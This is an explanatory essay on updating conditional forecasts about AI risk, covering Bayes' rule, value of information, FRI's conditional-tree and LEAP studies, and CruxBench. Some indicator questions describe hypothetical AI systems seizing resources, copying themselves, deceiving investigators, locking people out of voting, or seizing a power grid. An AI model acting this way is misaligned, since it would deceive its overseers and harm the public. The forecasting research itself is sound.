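# Updating conditional forecasts of AI futures after a surprising event

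## What a conditional forecast is and how an event changes it

A conditional forecast is the probability someone assigns to one event if another event happens. "AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century" is an ordinary forecast, while "If AI systems take over AI research by 2030, the chance is 15%" is a conditional one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts the ordinary question of whether the Democrats will win the next election with the conditional question of how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. Forecasters who study the long-run effects of AI rely on conditionals because the outcomes that worry them most are decades away, but events that might be relevant to those outcomes happen every few months. A forecaster who wrote down the conditional beforehand has at least a first answer when such an event happens, and doesn't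 have to work one out as the news breaks.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and the forecasts before it

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, running on a model it had not released, had resolved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each; only one had been solved before. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a singularity, or "blow up". The work took 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) gives an estimate of at least $10 million for computing and electricity, and adds that the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute subject expertise.

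Hardly anyone had expected this so soon. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd was much more bullish than most but gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution within the year at 5%. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median date was December 2035.

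A larger body of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI*, the institute assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters and devises methods for outcomes that are hard to forecast. Tetlock and Karger (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who forecast monthly. They are joined by 60 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and his collaborators first used the term "superforecasters" for the top 2% of entrants in a geopolitical tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, and the company Good Judgment Inc now certifies others. FRI also surveys members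 of the public, and it has begun repeating earlier questions to the panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026, which was the first to repeat a question from 2025.

LEAP had asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The expert median for 2040 was 60%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed in that piece, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

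Mayland based his 2% almost entirely on the LEAP question's rules, not on mathematics. Under those rules, a problem counts as solved when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits until a qualifying outlet has published the solution, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. Anyone who read the rules could give 2027 a probability close to zero, and Mayland looked forward to a better Brier score as a result. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better and 0 is perfect, while a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

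Those rules also mean that the September proof does not settle the LEAP question. The Clay Institute could recognise it in late 2028 at the earliest. In December 2026 the prizes were still unclaimed, and OpenAI had said it would not seek the money. Doubt about procedure therefore explains some of the difference between 20% and certainty, and Mayland suspected that the rules were lowering his colleagues' forecasts. They do not explain the whole error, though. Todd attributes his own 7% to having expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, on which AI was already doing well, and problems that need a new idea.

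A capability arrived years before most forecasters expected it, but the forecasts above, however good, don't show what else they should now change their minds about. A panellist who gave 20% to the proof and 5% to an AI-caused catastrophe has stated two separate beliefs without saying how one affects the other. Skill at proofs may be strong evidence about how soon AI will run its own research but weak evidence about danger. To show this, the panellist would also have to give conditional forecasts, such as the probability of a catastrophe if the proof is found.

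### Ultimate questions and indicators

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) sets out FRI's vocabulary for this. The *ultimate question* is the distant outcome the forecaster cares about most: in this study, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause. An *indicator* (some studies say "crux") is a nearer event whose outcome should change the forecast on the ultimate question. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for a probability of extinction and then what could plausibly happen that would change it substantially. An event was plausible if it had at least a 10% chance, in some cases assuming that an earlier event on the list had already happened.

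Question writers tightened the answers into quite specific indicators. One is met if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI system, at a cost of more than $5 million, because it has been seizing resources, manipulating people or copying itself. Another is met if, by 2030, AI systems prevent at least 5% of some country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Like Mayland's 2%, this precision matters because two people who read an indicator differently are forecasting different events.

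A *conditional tree* is a diagram that arranges the indicators in chronological order, with a probability on each branch and a forecast of the ultimate question at the end of each path. Researchers can rank candidate indicators by *value of information*, which is how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the ultimate question. An indicator may cause the outcome or only be a sign of it, and McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees to distinguish between the two.

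Forecasters already answer questions in this form. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) extinction question, four indicators, and a "conditional pair" for each indicator (the risk if the indicator happens and the risk if it does not). In the wave described in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panellists forecast many of the harms assuming a particular course of AI progress.

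### One branch, worked through

Let U be an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and let E be AI systems taking over most AI research by 2030. Suppose a forecaster thinks that U has a 5% chance of happening, that E has a 20% chance, and that U has a 15% chance if E happens. The last probability is written P(U|E) = 0.15, where the bar means "given". These numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

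Of 1,000 possible futures, E happens in 200, and 30 of those 200 (15%) end in catastrophe. The overall risk is 5%, or 50 catastrophes, so the other 20 must be among the 800 futures without E.

| | Catastrophe (U) | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E happens | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| E does not happen | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Twenty in 800 is 2.5%. The forecaster never stated that number and has no say in it, because the other three fix it. The rule at work is the law of total probability:

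P(U) = P(E) × P(U|E) + P(not E) × P(U|not E)

0.05 = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × P(U|not E), and so P(U|not E) = 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025.

An *update* is the change in a probability after new evidence. If E happens, this forecaster's update is from 5% up to 15%; if 2030 passes without it, the update is from 5% down to 2.5%. (This assumes that the forecaster knows for sure whether E happened and has learned nothing else of importance. A doubtful report of E should move the forecast only part of the way.)

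By the same law, if P(U) is 5% and P(E) is 20%, P(U|E) cannot exceed 25%, because at 25% all 50 catastrophes are already in the futures with E. Someone who forecasts 5% for U, 20% for E, and 40% for U given E has contradicted themselves and needs to change at least one of the three numbers.

People often contradict themselves in this way, and the contradiction can be useful. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who puts U at about 10% without much thought, then estimates the probability of a related event and the risk with and without it, and finds that these imply 13%. Molly thinks the second figure is better considered and that the gap shows the related event was worth thinking about. That seems right as a rule of thumb, although the algebra doesn't show which of the four estimates was careless. AI forecasting systems have had trouble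 too, doing significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026.

### The same update by Bayes' rule

We can also derive the 15% by reading the table by columns. Of the 50 futures that end in catastrophe, 30 contain E, so P(E|U) = 0.6. Of the 950 that do not, 170 contain E, so P(E|not U) is about 0.179. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a *Bayes factor* of about 3.35. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

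Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

odds after the evidence = odds before × Bayes factor

Before E, the forecaster's odds on catastrophe are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, which is about 0.053. Multiplying them by 3.35 gives about 0.176, or 3 to 17. That is 3 chances in 20, or 15%, as before.

The odds form separates the strength of the evidence from the forecaster's starting probability, so two people can agree on the first while differing widely on the second. If both multiply their odds by 3.35, a forecaster who began at 1% moves to about 3.3%, and one who began at 40% moves to about 69%. They judged the evidence to be equally strong, even though the first moved by about two percentage points and the second by 29. Someone who saw only the percentage-point changes would wrongly conclude that the first forecaster had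 dismissed the event.

Updating a forecast of catastrophe also requires an estimate of how likely the event was in futures that turn out fine. If AI takes over AI research in 60% of the futures that end badly and in 50% of those that do not, the Bayes factor is 1.2, and a 5% risk rises to just under 6%. The Navier–Stokes proof astonished people, which shows that they had thought it improbable. But if it was equally improbable in safe and dangerous futures, it should not change the forecast of catastrophe. A forecaster who wants to raise that forecast because of the proof needs some reason to think that such a proof, at such a date, is more likely in futures that end in catastrophe. For example, the forecaster might argue that AI is moving faster than expected, and that fast progress leaves less time for safety work. How strong a reason this is remains a matter of judgement.

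### Why expected updates cancel out

The forecast could rise by 10 points (a 20% chance) or fall by 2.5 points (an 80% chance). Weighted by probability, that is 2 points up and 2 points down, so the expected change is zero.

By the law of total probability, today's forecast is the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts, each weighted by how likely it is. A forecaster can therefore expect their forecast to change, but not to rise or fall on average. This is usually called *conservation of expected evidence*. It implies that a forecaster who expects to be more worried later should be more worried now. For example, someone who says 5% today but is confident of saying 10% by next Christmas should already say something close to 10%.

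The most common way to break the rule is to revise the forecast for only one outcome. Our forecaster might say that the risk rises to 15% if E happens and stays at 5% otherwise. But the weighted average of those forecasts is 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5, or 7%, so they imply that the current risk is 7%, not 5%. The forecaster should either raise the current forecast or lower the forecast for the case where E doesn't happen.

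Several surprises in a row can point the same way without a forecaster having broken the rule, because the rule concerns what the forecaster expects beforehand. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and that he often set his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend held, and most of the forecasts that missed were too slow. These misses reflected a single uncertainty that affected several questions, and splitting the difference was reasonable at the time. Missing in the same direction year after year is harder to excuse. Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A forecaster who has raised the same kind of estimate three years in a row and expects to raise it again should raise it now.

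### When nothing happens

If E would have raised the estimated risk, then learning that E did not happen must lower it. In the running example, the Bayes factor for "E did not happen" is 0.4 divided by 0.821, or about 0.49, which lowers the estimate from 5% to 2.5%.

Each year that passes without E should lower the forecast risk slightly. Suppose the 20% chance of E is spread evenly over the four years from 2027 to 2030, and E would be equally alarming in any of them. The risk should fall to about 4.5% after one year without E, 3.9% after two, 3.2% after three and 2.5% after four. A forecaster who revises only when something happens will make every increase but miss these gradual decreases, and over the years will become more alarmed than the evidence supports.

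How much E's absence changes the forecast depends on how likely E was. If E had a 2% chance of happening instead of 20%, its absence would lower the risk only from 5% to 4.8%. Hearing nothing about E is also weak evidence that it didn't happen if it could have happened inside a company without outsiders knowing.

If an event would have been reassuring, its failure to occur is a reason to worry more. For example, one indicator that the experts interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues found especially informative is the absence, by 2070, of an artificial general intelligence that is both highly capable and, according to the tests and expert surveys of the day, aligned with human intentions.

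## Choosing the events that go on the tree

A forecaster could write a conditional forecast for almost any event, but each one takes time, so a tree can include only a few. From May 2022 to October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tested a method for choosing them. It starts with interviews about AI-caused extinction and ends with forecasters estimating how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts.

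### Interviewing people for indicators

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer explained what a conditional tree is and then asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction by 2100, as a single, all-things-considered number. An answer such as "very likely, if we do nothing" can't be the starting point because it is conditional on one branch of the tree coming true.

The interviewer then asked the interviewee to brainstorm events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030 and would most raise their probability of extinction. The interviewee picked the best candidate, or joined several with "and" or "or", as long as the result was a yes-or-no question. They then gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event happened. They repeated this for 2050 and 2070, usually following a path on which the signs of danger grew stronger. People who expected rapid progress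 found these dates too late, so the interviewers began letting them choose their own. The interviewers asked people who already thought extinction very likely for reassuring events instead. The researchers also promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview yielded one of the most informative questions.

Their notes on what went wrong can help anyone repeating the exercise. Interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than duller, more likely ones. The interviewers also failed to ask how likely each event was, and later regretted it. Without that probability, nobody can calculate the risk if the event doesn't happen, or how informative the event is.

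### Writing the questions

FRI's question writers turned the interviews into 75 questions. They drafted several versions of each and looked for cases where the rules would lead to a "yes" even though the intended kind of event hadn't happened, or a "no" even though it had. They also moved thresholds when an answer looked almost certain in advance, since learning it would be unlikely to change anyone's mind.

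One interviewee, for example, worried about an AI system doing something bad or deceptive after its release, with an investigation finding that this was no mistake. The finished question has three routes to a "yes" by 2030:

- An official or company inquiry into an unintended action by a leading lab's system reports that the system acted, or may have acted, deceptively.
- Such a system does at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans or deceiving people about them.
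- A leading lab reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively.

The third route requires no damage. The researchers labelled this question a "deceptive AI warning shot". Someone who saw only the label would probably imagine something much more serious than the rules require. Experts gave the question a 66% chance of resolving yes, and superforecasters gave it 32%.

### Collecting forecasts for both branches

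Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute forecasting each question. The researchers kept 11 questions, mostly high-scoring ones, plus two drawn at random from the lower half as a check. They later restored two more. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of these 13. A separate group of 11 experts, nearly all of whom put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, each answered three or six questions chosen at random.

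For every question, respondents gave the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. Those two numbers and their overall forecast of extinction determine the probability of extinction if the event doesn't happen. Respondents' numbers often contradicted each other at first, and the survey then asked them to revise.

The snap round was a poor way to filter questions. For the questions about 2030, the superforecasters' one-minute and 20-minute ratings had a correlation of 0.03, effectively zero, although ratings of the later questions were much steadier. In the snap round, every superforecaster's answers implied that growth in revenue from deep learning carried no information about extinction, but when they thought for longer, it ranked second among the 2030 questions. FRI staff and collaborators filtered the experts' questions by guessing which ones the experts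 would find informative. They guessed badly, since a question from the random draw, about AI systems buying goods on their own, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. There may well be better questions among the 62 that the researchers dropped.

### Value of information

To rank the questions, the researchers used value of information (VOI), the expected fall in uncertainty about the ultimate question. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a probability p it is

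H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. VOI is the entropy of today's forecast minus the average entropy of tomorrow's, weighting each branch by its probability:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(E) × H(P(U|E)) + P(not E) × H(P(U|not E))]

In the running example, U is an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and E is AI taking over most AI research by 2030.

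| | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 5% | 0.286 |
| E happens | 20% | 15% | 0.610 |
| E does not happen | 80% | 2.5% | 0.169 |

The average entropy after the answer is 0.20 × 0.610 + 0.80 × 0.169, or 0.257 bits. The VOI is therefore 0.286 − 0.257, or about 0.03 bits, which is 10% of the forecaster's initial uncertainty.

If E happens, the forecaster ends up *less* certain than before, because 15% is closer to a coin toss than 5% is. Entropy alone would count that news as a loss, though it is plainly informative. An equivalent formula avoids this oddity by measuring how far each branch moves the forecast, whichever way it moves. For a move from p to p′, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

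p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]

This gives 0.101 bits if E happens and 0.012 bits if it does not. The weighted average is again about 0.03 bits. The two formulas always give the same average if the forecasts obey the law of total probability.

VOI in bits is hard to compare between people who start with different amounts of uncertainty. The experts in the study put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average, which leaves about 0.65 bits of uncertainty. The superforecasters' average was 0.25%, which leaves only 0.025 bits. Even learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction could remove no more than that for a superforecaster with the average forecast, so every question would have a VOI near zero. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each person's VOI by the entropy of that person's own forecast of the ultimate question. The result is the *percentage of maximum*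 VOI, the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove. For E, it is the 10% above. The researchers calculated this percentage for each respondent and then averaged it over the group.

### What experts and superforecasters found informative

The table gives the average percentage of maximum for seven of the study's questions and for the best of ten popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

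| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response does not reduce the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI locks many people out of their money, voting, travel or the like by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
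| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Heavy AI investment, hard alignment problems and little political attention to safety by 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform question: OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved the core of superintelligence alignment | 0.28% | not asked |

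Even the best question would remove only about 6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The made-up numbers in the running example are generous by comparison.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the platform questions (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap about one time in 40). For later dates the ratio was 11, but there were too few questions to rule out chance. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. People answer platform questions because they find them interesting, and nobody wrote those questions to reveal anything about extinction. The question of whether a language model beats a grandmaster at chess, for example, scored 0.00%. Most of the interview questions had already passed a screening for informativeness. The two that the researchers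 had drawn at random from the lower half scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the best platform question. The ninefold advantage therefore applies to interview questions selected for informativeness, and is little evidence about the average interview question.

Superforecasters favoured events in which AI does visible harm, while experts favoured questions about whether anyone had learned to align advanced systems. Assuming that there would be no aligned AGI by 2070 raised the experts' estimated risk by half on average, but lowered the superforecasters' by a fifth, perhaps because the superforecasters took it to mean that there would be no AGI of any kind. An organisation that builds one tree for everybody will have to show both groups' estimates, because an average would hide the disagreement.

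Experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions (5.9% of the maximum on average) than from those resolving by 2030 (0.63%). This suggests that the next few years may not settle the argument. Similarly, FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* attributes little of the disagreement between worried and sceptical forecasters to the 2030 indicators it examined.

All of these scores come from very few people. One superforecaster produced most of the 3.55% score for AI locking people out of their affairs. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance but thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, and so rated it at 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Leaving out that one rating would cut the average for all the 2030 interview questions by about a third. One strong opinion also lifted the top score, 6.34%. The researchers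 kept such answers because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is a fair reason, but it means the ranking of the questions depends heavily on single answers, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

The expert figures are even less reliable. A reader asked the Forecasting Research Institute why experts thought a warning shot would raise the risk rather than prompt people to reduce it. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each event, and that a different kind of warning shot had led a similar group to lower its estimate of the risk.

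### From a ranked list to a tree

A ranked list treats each event separately, but a tree also needs forecasts for combinations of events, and a forecaster cannot get these by multiplying the individual updates. On average, the superforecasters expected the four indicators that the researchers chose for the tree (the million deaths, the lockout, the power-seeking AI and the pathogens) to multiply the risk by 23, 13, 2.4 and 1.9. Together that would be a factor of about 1,400, which would raise their average risk of 0.25% to an impossible 350%. Outliers inflate these averages, but multiplying would be wrong even without them. When two events are signs of the same underlying danger, the second is less surprising once the first has happened, so it warrants a smaller update.

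The researchers therefore asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" for the four indicators. Seven replied, giving the probability of each combination and the probability of extinction if it occurred. They estimated that the risk would be 10.7 times the current average if all four events happened, and 0.3 times if none did. Answering these questions is demanding, and each extra indicator doubles the number of combinations, so ten indicators would need 1,024. A practical tree has to stay small or use a few broad scenarios instead of many separate events.

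The exercise may also have changed the starting forecasts. Two of the seven forecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of overall risk between the main survey in July 2023 and this one in early 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers could not tell whether the two changed their minds because of events in those months or because they had thought through the combinations.

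### Why dramatic events score low

Suppose the forecaster in the running example considers a second event, D, in which an AI system seizes a country's power grid and holds it for a month. The forecaster gives D a 0.1% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if D happens. D would be much stronger evidence than E, with a Bayes factor of 19 against 3.35. Yet its VOI is only about 0.0012 bits, or 0.4% of the maximum. D almost certainly won't happen, and its absence would lower the forecast only from 5% to 4.95%.

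An event scores low when it is rare and most of the risk lies in futures where it doesn't happen, so rarity alone is not enough. The superforecaster with the outlying answer gave the lockout only a 0.5% chance, but half of this person's probability of extinction came from futures where a lockout happened first.

VOI is the right guide to what to monitor, because it averages over both answers, but it is not the right guide to what to prepare for. If D happened, the forecaster would need a new estimate within hours, while reports were confused and other people were alarmed. Writing down a rough conditional forecast beforehand takes a few minutes, which seems worthwhile for an event that would move the forecast from 5% to 50%.

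VOI also depends on the forecaster's estimate of how likely the event is, and a surprise is often a sign that this estimate was wrong. If D really had a 2% chance, its score would rise from 0.4% to about 9% of the maximum, almost as high as E's. The 10% threshold in the interviews has the same weakness. Todd and the top forecasters of summer 2026 all gave less than a 10% chance to a proof like the Navier–Stokes one, so under that threshold they would have left it off the tree. A sensible compromise is to choose the tree's branches by VOI and keep a short separate list of improbable events with large Bayes factors, each with a rough conditional forecast.

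### Making the method cheaper

The full procedure took 24 interviews, a team of question writers and several long surveys. The experts were much keener to propose questions than to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and suggest that language models might do some of the work.

Models can already write clear questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that drafted about 14,000 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents that discarded all but 1,499. From a sample that a human expert checked, the researchers estimate that about 96% had a clear answer, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. These questions concerned events of the following three months, so they were easier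 to define precisely than questions about 2050. AI forecasts also improved when a model first broke a question into subquestions, with the Brier score falling from 0.141 to 0.132. But choosing informative questions is a separate skill from writing clear ones, because the answer to a clear question can still be irrelevant to the outcome that matters.

### Testing questions against real updates

FRI's ratings record how much people *expected* to change their forecasts. We don't yet know whether they will change them that much, and even the earliest of the study's main questions run until 2030. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the wait by using prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a public forecast that changes with the news.

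The researchers took 293 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and treated each as an ultimate question. For each one, eight language models read up to ten news articles from before a chosen date, and each model proposed an indicator that should resolve within the next 30 days or so. Another AI system worked out whether and when the indicator had resolved. The researchers then compared the market's average price over the 24 hours before the indicator resolved with its average over the 24 hours after, and scored the change by KL divergence.

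An indicator's value of information (VOI) is an average over both branches, and only one branch happens, so a single price move cannot measure it. Averaging the moves over many indicators does estimate the typical VOI of a model's suggestions, as long as prices are equally likely to be too high or too low, so that expected updates cancel. In a check of this assumption on 2,088 pairs of prices, the later price was on average equal to the earlier one.

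The best of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits per indicator. Picking a random moment in the same period would have scored 0.007, because prices move anyway. Picking the moment of the largest price move, which is possible only in hindsight, would have scored 0.129. Only three models did significantly better than random timing.

The eight models' scores had a correlation of 0.90 with a general index of capability, so more capable models seem to choose better indicators, though eight is a small sample. The test could not include the latest models, which are stronger, because their training data might contain the outcomes. They should do better if the trend continues, but the trend does not show how close they would come to the hindsight score.

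The indicators were also somewhat useful in practice. Dai and colleagues gave three other models an indicator and its answer, then asked them to forecast the ultimate question. With Claude Opus 4.6's indicators, the models' Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176.

An indicator's score often depended on its wording. One market was on whether the items stolen from the Louvre would be recovered by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the indicator of whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed whether a suspect would be arrested *and charged*. When the police arrested two men on 25 October, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and Claude's indicator scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek's scored only 0.002 bits, because the charges came four days later, when the price already reflected the news.

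The LEAP question about Millennium problems would have the same fault if it were used as an indicator. Forecasters will have taken the Navier–Stokes proof into account long before the Clay Institute recognises it. An indicator should resolve when the informative news arrives, even if a formal decision would be easier to verify.

CruxBench also has limits. Other news may have moved a market's price at the moment an indicator resolved, and 64% of the indicators resolved to "no" because the deadline passed, which seldom moves a market much. Most importantly, the markets ran for months, so doing well on them doesn't show that a model can find good indicators of a catastrophe decades away.

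Forecasters may also be unable to identify the important questions just by thinking about them. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models list in advance the factual questions on which their forecasts would differ, then generated many forecasts of the same event and identified the actual disagreements. For 59 basketball games, the predicted and actual disagreements overlapped on 13% of the topics, whereas randomly mixing the two lists would have given 39%. The models were small, and the test weighted every disagreement equally, regardless of how much it would have changed the forecast. Nobody has run the same test on people. But FRI's interviews also rely on people knowing what their forecasts depend on, so it would be worth collecting several independent forecasts, with their reasoning, and searching them for disagreements that the interviews missed.

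## Using scenarios as branches

Most published scenarios need more work before they can replace a tree's many separate indicators, because nobody can update a forecast with them without knowing how likely each one is and how to recognise it. The think tank CFG, for example, describes its AI scenarios as "not predictive" and offers them as a way to think through plausible trajectories and decisions, which is a sensible use for them.

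### From a story to a branch

A branch needs a rule for deciding, on a stated date, whether its scenario holds. "AI transforms science" lacks such a rule, but a forecaster could add one by counting the scenario as true if most members of a named panel say in December 2030 that AI has transformed science.

The rules must also put every possible future into exactly one scenario. If two scenarios overlap, applying the law of total probability counts the shared futures twice, and if there is a gap, the total leaves out some of the probability. Gaps are more common than overlaps, because writers describe the futures that interest them and leave out the dull ones. An "anything else" branch closes the gap, but it needs its own probability, and the probabilities of all the branches must add up to 100%.

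A forecaster who wants to update before 2030 needs indicators that are more likely to appear by a given date in some scenarios than in others. Suppose a coding milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by mid-2027 if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slow. If the milestone arrives by then, the odds of rapid progress against slow progress triple.

### Why detail makes a scenario less likely

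Let A be "AI takes over most AI research by 2030" and B be "spies steal the model that does it". The probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A)

which can never exceed P(A). A story with ten details, each 90% likely given the ones before, has only a 35% chance of being entirely right. With details that are 80% likely, the chance is 11%.

Detailed stories nevertheless tend to feel *more* likely, because each event explains the next and the whole is easy to picture. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then break off relations. Another group, asked about a break in relations for any reason, gave a lower probability.

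LEAP's "rapid progress" scenario would be extremely improbable if every detail had to come true. In it, a single AI agent writes a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, turns it into a two-hour film, negotiates the contracts for both and runs the marketing. Robots put away the dishes according to local custom and fix the plumbing as they go. FRI avoided the problem by asking which of three scenarios *best matches* the world. Each scenario then represents every future that resembles it more than the other two, including futures more extreme than any of them. The branches therefore cover every possible future, but each probability applies to a whole group of futures, and a reader who sees it printed beside a scenario will easily mistake it for the probability of the scenario itself.

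### LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid progress

Tetlock and Karger give the full descriptions, which concern what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people have adopted it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Largely autonomous labs make quick improvements, but no revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
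| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with normal editing | Good enough for a major prize |
| Cars | Not fully autonomous | Drive anywhere a person can | 99.9% safer than human drivers, and can go off-road |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some modern homes | As fast as most people in any US home | Faster than most people in any home in the world |

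A capability counts only if it is about as reliable as a professional was in 2025 and the computing costs no more than that professional's salary for the same amount of time.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows how hard these boundaries are to apply. It goes well beyond the research described under slow progress, but its estimated cost was far more than any mathematician earns in the same time, so it doesn't yet count under the cost rule. FRI also didn't say how to weigh excellent mathematics against poor robotics. It told panellists that progress might be uneven and asked them to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. Two people who agree on every fact could therefore still choose different scenarios.

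### The "23% chance of rapid progress"

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked its panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. These are forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities of the scenarios, just as a pollster who expects a party to get 23% of the vote is not giving it a 23% chance of winning. Tetlock and Karger first reported the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

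A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the problem. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, then showed how much the answers to the possible questions differ. In an example adapted from that post, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster expects 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. The forecaster also gives "rapid" a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't.

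| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the most common choice? | 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by squared error) | 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? (scored by absolute error) | 20% |

LEAP asked what share of panellists would choose a scenario and, according to titotal, scores the answer by squared error. A forecaster's view of AI can't be inferred from this answer. Someone who gives rapid progress an even chance and thinks the panel will be unanimous and correct should answer 50%, as should someone who expects half the panellists to choose "rapid" whatever happens. It is also unclear how forecasters understood the question, which ran to three and a half pages with the descriptions. At least one superforecaster admitted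 to misreading it.

FRI corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The researchers defended the question on the grounds that a future vote can settle it, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. They also noted that the report's main findings did not depend on this number. Both points are fair, but the 23% still can't be used as the probability of a branch. titotal suggested asking directly how likely each scenario is, and then adding questions about the panel that FRI can score.

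The most useful of these questions for a tree is how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, because it has a date and a rule, and its answer is a genuine probability. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question: how likely is it that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists? The median expert answer was 80%.

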